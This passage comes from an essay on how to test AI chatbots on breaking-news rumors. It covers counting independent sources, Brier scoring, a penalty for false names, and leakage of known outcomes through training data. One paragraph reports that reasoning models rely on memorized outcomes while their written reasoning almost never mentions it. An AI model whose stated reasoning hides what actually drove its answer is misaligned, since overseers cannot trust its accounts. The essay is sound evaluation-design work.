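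**Independent sources.** The record groups copies of the same report, so the organizers know how many separate sources support each claim. The test can't just ask a system for that number, because a model can identify a feature of the evidence without using it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. Several models almost always recognized which source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B was one of them, but it made the same choices after the researchers swapped the two sources' records. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choices completely. Changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at taking independence into account.

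The organizers should therefore run the replay twice, once with three copies of one report and once with three independent reports, and compare the answers. They should also shuffle the documents, because the order of the evidence shifted one model's choices by 44 points in Zhang and colleagues' study.

### Scoring stated probabilities

The record shows whether an answer was reasonable when the system gave it. It doesn't show whether claims that a system calls 70% likely prove true 70% of the time, which requires the outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

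Brier score = (p − y)²

Each claim's score is (p − y)², where p is the probability the system gave the claim and y is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better. A system that gives a claim 90% scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a system that gives every claim 50% always scores 0.25. A sensible estimate can still score badly on a single claim, so only the average over many claims is informative.

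Of PHEME's 227 settled threads, 159 were about true claims and 68 about false ones. A system that confirms every claim scores 68/227, or 0.30, and one that denies every claim scores 159/227, or 0.70. A third system assigns every claim a 70% chance of being true, because 70% of the settled threads were about true claims. It scores 0.09 on each true claim and 0.49 on each false one, for an average of 0.21.

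If a share q of claims is true and a system always states p, its average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the penalty for not telling claims apart, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong share. With q = 0.7, the first term is 0.21, so a system has to score below 0.21 on these threads to show that it can tell true rumors from false ones.

The unsettled threads could change this comparison. If all 103 of their claims were false, denying everything would score 0.48, slightly better than the 0.52 for confirming everything, but always saying 70% would still do best, at 0.30. The base rate also has to suit the event. On the settled Germanwings threads, always saying 70% would score 0.31, worse than always saying 50%. A useful system would start from a base rate and move away from it as evidence arrives. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*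 (2026) does this with a prompt that gives a model a starting score and the replies in time order, along with an instruction to stay near the starting score if the evidence is weak.

Squaring the gap removes the incentive to overstate confidence. If the organizers averaged the plain gap instead, confirming everything would score 0.30 and always saying 70% would score 0.42, so the overconfident system would win.

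Chatbots seldom give a percentage unless someone asks, and their numbers depend on how the tester asks. Models that give a single estimate tend to choose extreme values. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, the share of extreme answers fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. A test should therefore give every system the same request, in a separate conversation so that the request doesn't change the ordinary answer.

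### A penalty for false names

The Brier score treats a false claim about a closed airport and a false accusation of murder as equal errors. PHEME's labels don't show how many threads accused someone, so suppose that 10 of the 227 did, five of them correctly. A fourth system could give other claims a 70% probability but respond to accusations by withholding the name and reporting that the police have not named anyone. Each of its ten responses to accusations would count as a 50% probability and score 0.25.

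The table adds a penalty for each of the five false accusations that a system repeats. Saying that an innocent man is "70% likely" to be the attacker counts as repeating the accusation. With a penalty of 10, repeating one false accusation counts as much as giving ten completely wrong answers about other claims.

| System | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds names, otherwise says 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
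| Always says 70% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Confirms everything | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Denies everything | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without the penalty, a system that accuses five innocent people scores almost the same as one that accuses none. With a penalty of 25, the system that denies everything moves from last place to second, although it is wrong about 159 of the 227 claims. It overtakes the system that confirms everything once the penalty exceeds about 18, and the system that gives every claim a 70% probability once the penalty exceeds about 22.

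Denying everything can be dangerous too. If two of the true claims were tsunami warnings and dismissing either also carried a penalty of 25, the system that denies everything would score 0.92 and fall back to last place. The ranking therefore depends on how the organizers weigh a false accusation against a missed warning, which data can't settle. They should publish the weights before running the test and report false accusations and dismissals separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

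### Models that already know the ending

Today's models were trained on text about the Boston bombing. In a replay, a model might avoid naming Tripathi because it learned the right answer in training, so the result would be weak evidence of how it would handle a new attack.

Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on the two groups of questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy coverage makes such events harder for models to ignore. Most attacks and disasters worth replaying also got heavy coverage.

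Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, because the old questions might have been easier. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data ended earlier. The two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. The models trained to reason at length had the larger gap, even though they almost never mentioned later events.

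The cleanest way to keep a model from relying on memory is to use events from after its training data ends. Organizers would have to keep adding events as companies release new models. They could also disguise old ones. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) replaced every name in five real events and shifted all the dates within each event by the same amount, up to 180 days. They released an event only if none of three AI models could identify it. Restoring the real names and dates improved the probability scores by one point out of 100 on average, so memory seems to have helped little with these events.

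Boston would be harder to disguise, because a bombed marathon, two brothers and a wrongly accused student are enough to identify it. A system also can't look up a disguised event on the web, so this method doesn't test web search, which is part of what an AI news system does. For any event, the organizers should first ask the questions without supplying any reports. If a model still gives the right name, they should drop that question.

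### Invented events and live tests

Invented events avoid the memory problem, but they may be unrealistic. Glockner and colleagues used a language model to write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, with news articles and questions. Their best model overall answered 79% of one type of question correctly when it had all the evidence, but when evidence was missing, it recognized this only 42% of the time. They couldn't measure how natural the articles were, because no real articles covered the same events. The questions were also partly guessable, since GPT-4 Turbo got 54% of the same type of question right when choosing from four options without any articles.

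Invented news is also likely to be tidier than real news. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) uses timelines generated from real news stories, in which later reports revise numbers, locations or who was responsible. In one, the death toll linked to battery fires rises from three to eight. Real rumors also involve misheard police radio, jokes that readers take literally and old photos. Invented events are therefore best for comparing two versions of the same story, such as one with copied reports and one with independent reports, since both versions are equally artificial. They are a poor basis for estimating how often a chatbot will name the wrong person in a real crisis.

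A live test uses real events and the actual product, including the router, the software that decides whether to search. But nobody can run it again, because the web and the product will both have changed. Testers can still compare several chatbots fairly by asking them the same questions at the same minute. They can also save the answers, cited pages and public posts for a later replay. A replay tests how a system weighs evidence, but not whether it would have searched or what it would have found. Only the companies can replay those steps, because they have the search index and the router.

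### Disputes over the record

People will disagree about what sources had published at a given moment and what it meant. Even judging how a rumor turned out is difficult. *All-in-one* reports that when one of its researchers labeled rumors from the five largest PHEME events as true, false or unverified, the labels matched the journalists' only 60% to 65% of the time.

The organizers can reduce disagreement by recording only what was public. The FBI's private assurance to the Tripathi family, for example, wouldn't belong in the record, and a system shouldn't lose points for missing it. Two journalists should build the record separately, from the original posts and in a single time zone, to avoid timing errors like those in published accounts of the Boston case. Where the journalists can't agree, the organizers can score the answers both ways. If the two scorings rank any systems differently,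 the organizers should say that the test can't rank those systems.

### Old posts and new platforms

PHEME's tweets date from 2014 and 2015, before Grok, Community Notes or convincing AI-written posts. A test that used only old tweets would miss the false eyewitness accounts that anyone can now generate in bulk. Filtering such accounts out of newer data would be difficult. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested whether software could tell AI-written posts from human ones across nine disasters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, 14 off-the-shelf setups scored between 0.40 and 0.52. A detector adjusted to disaster posts reached 0.82, but much of its performance came from surface features such as hashtags, links and length.

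Old data is still useful for developing the measures, because it comes with labels and known outcomes. The organizers could add AI-written posts to the data from an old event to see whether a system's answers get worse. But estimating how often today's products fail requires data from recent events. The organizers could also adjust a system on some events and test it on others to see whether it works beyond the places and phrases of one disaster.

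### What researchers have already built

Several recent benchmarks contain parts of this test. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) has a model estimate a probability on one date, then again on a later date with a news item added. *FRESCO* (2026) mixes current passages with outdated ones from older revisions of a page and tests whether software ranks the current ones first. In *SocietyBench*, models estimate what will happen next at 25 successive dates in each event. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 75 out of 100. Always answering 50% would earn 50 on the probability questions. *SocietyBench* scores each probability by its distance from the outcome, but the models ranked in the same order under the Brier score, which squares that distance.

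StreamBench, introduced in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a replay of news reports. It uses 15,354 articles about 605 events and shows a model only those published up to the time of the question. The latest state of a wildfire may appear in fewer articles than an earlier one, much as a correction may appear in fewer posts than the rumor. Organizing the key facts by event raised accuracy on questions about time by up to 9.6 percentage points, but the models still had trouble tracking the current situation. StreamBench gives every article about an event the same time, so it can't show what a system would have answered ten minutes before or after a correction.

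*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail when Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a method in which a model first lists the answer each document supports and then compares the rival answers. Saving that list would show whether a system that failed the test never received the correction or received it and chose the rumor anyway.

None of these benchmarks measures how often a system falsely names someone, and none follows real rumors minute by minute. PHEME would be an easy place to start, because the tweets that settled 129 of its threads show when a correct answer became available. That would be enough to try out the measure of delay. Testing today's models without the reports would show which of these decade-old stories they already learned in training.
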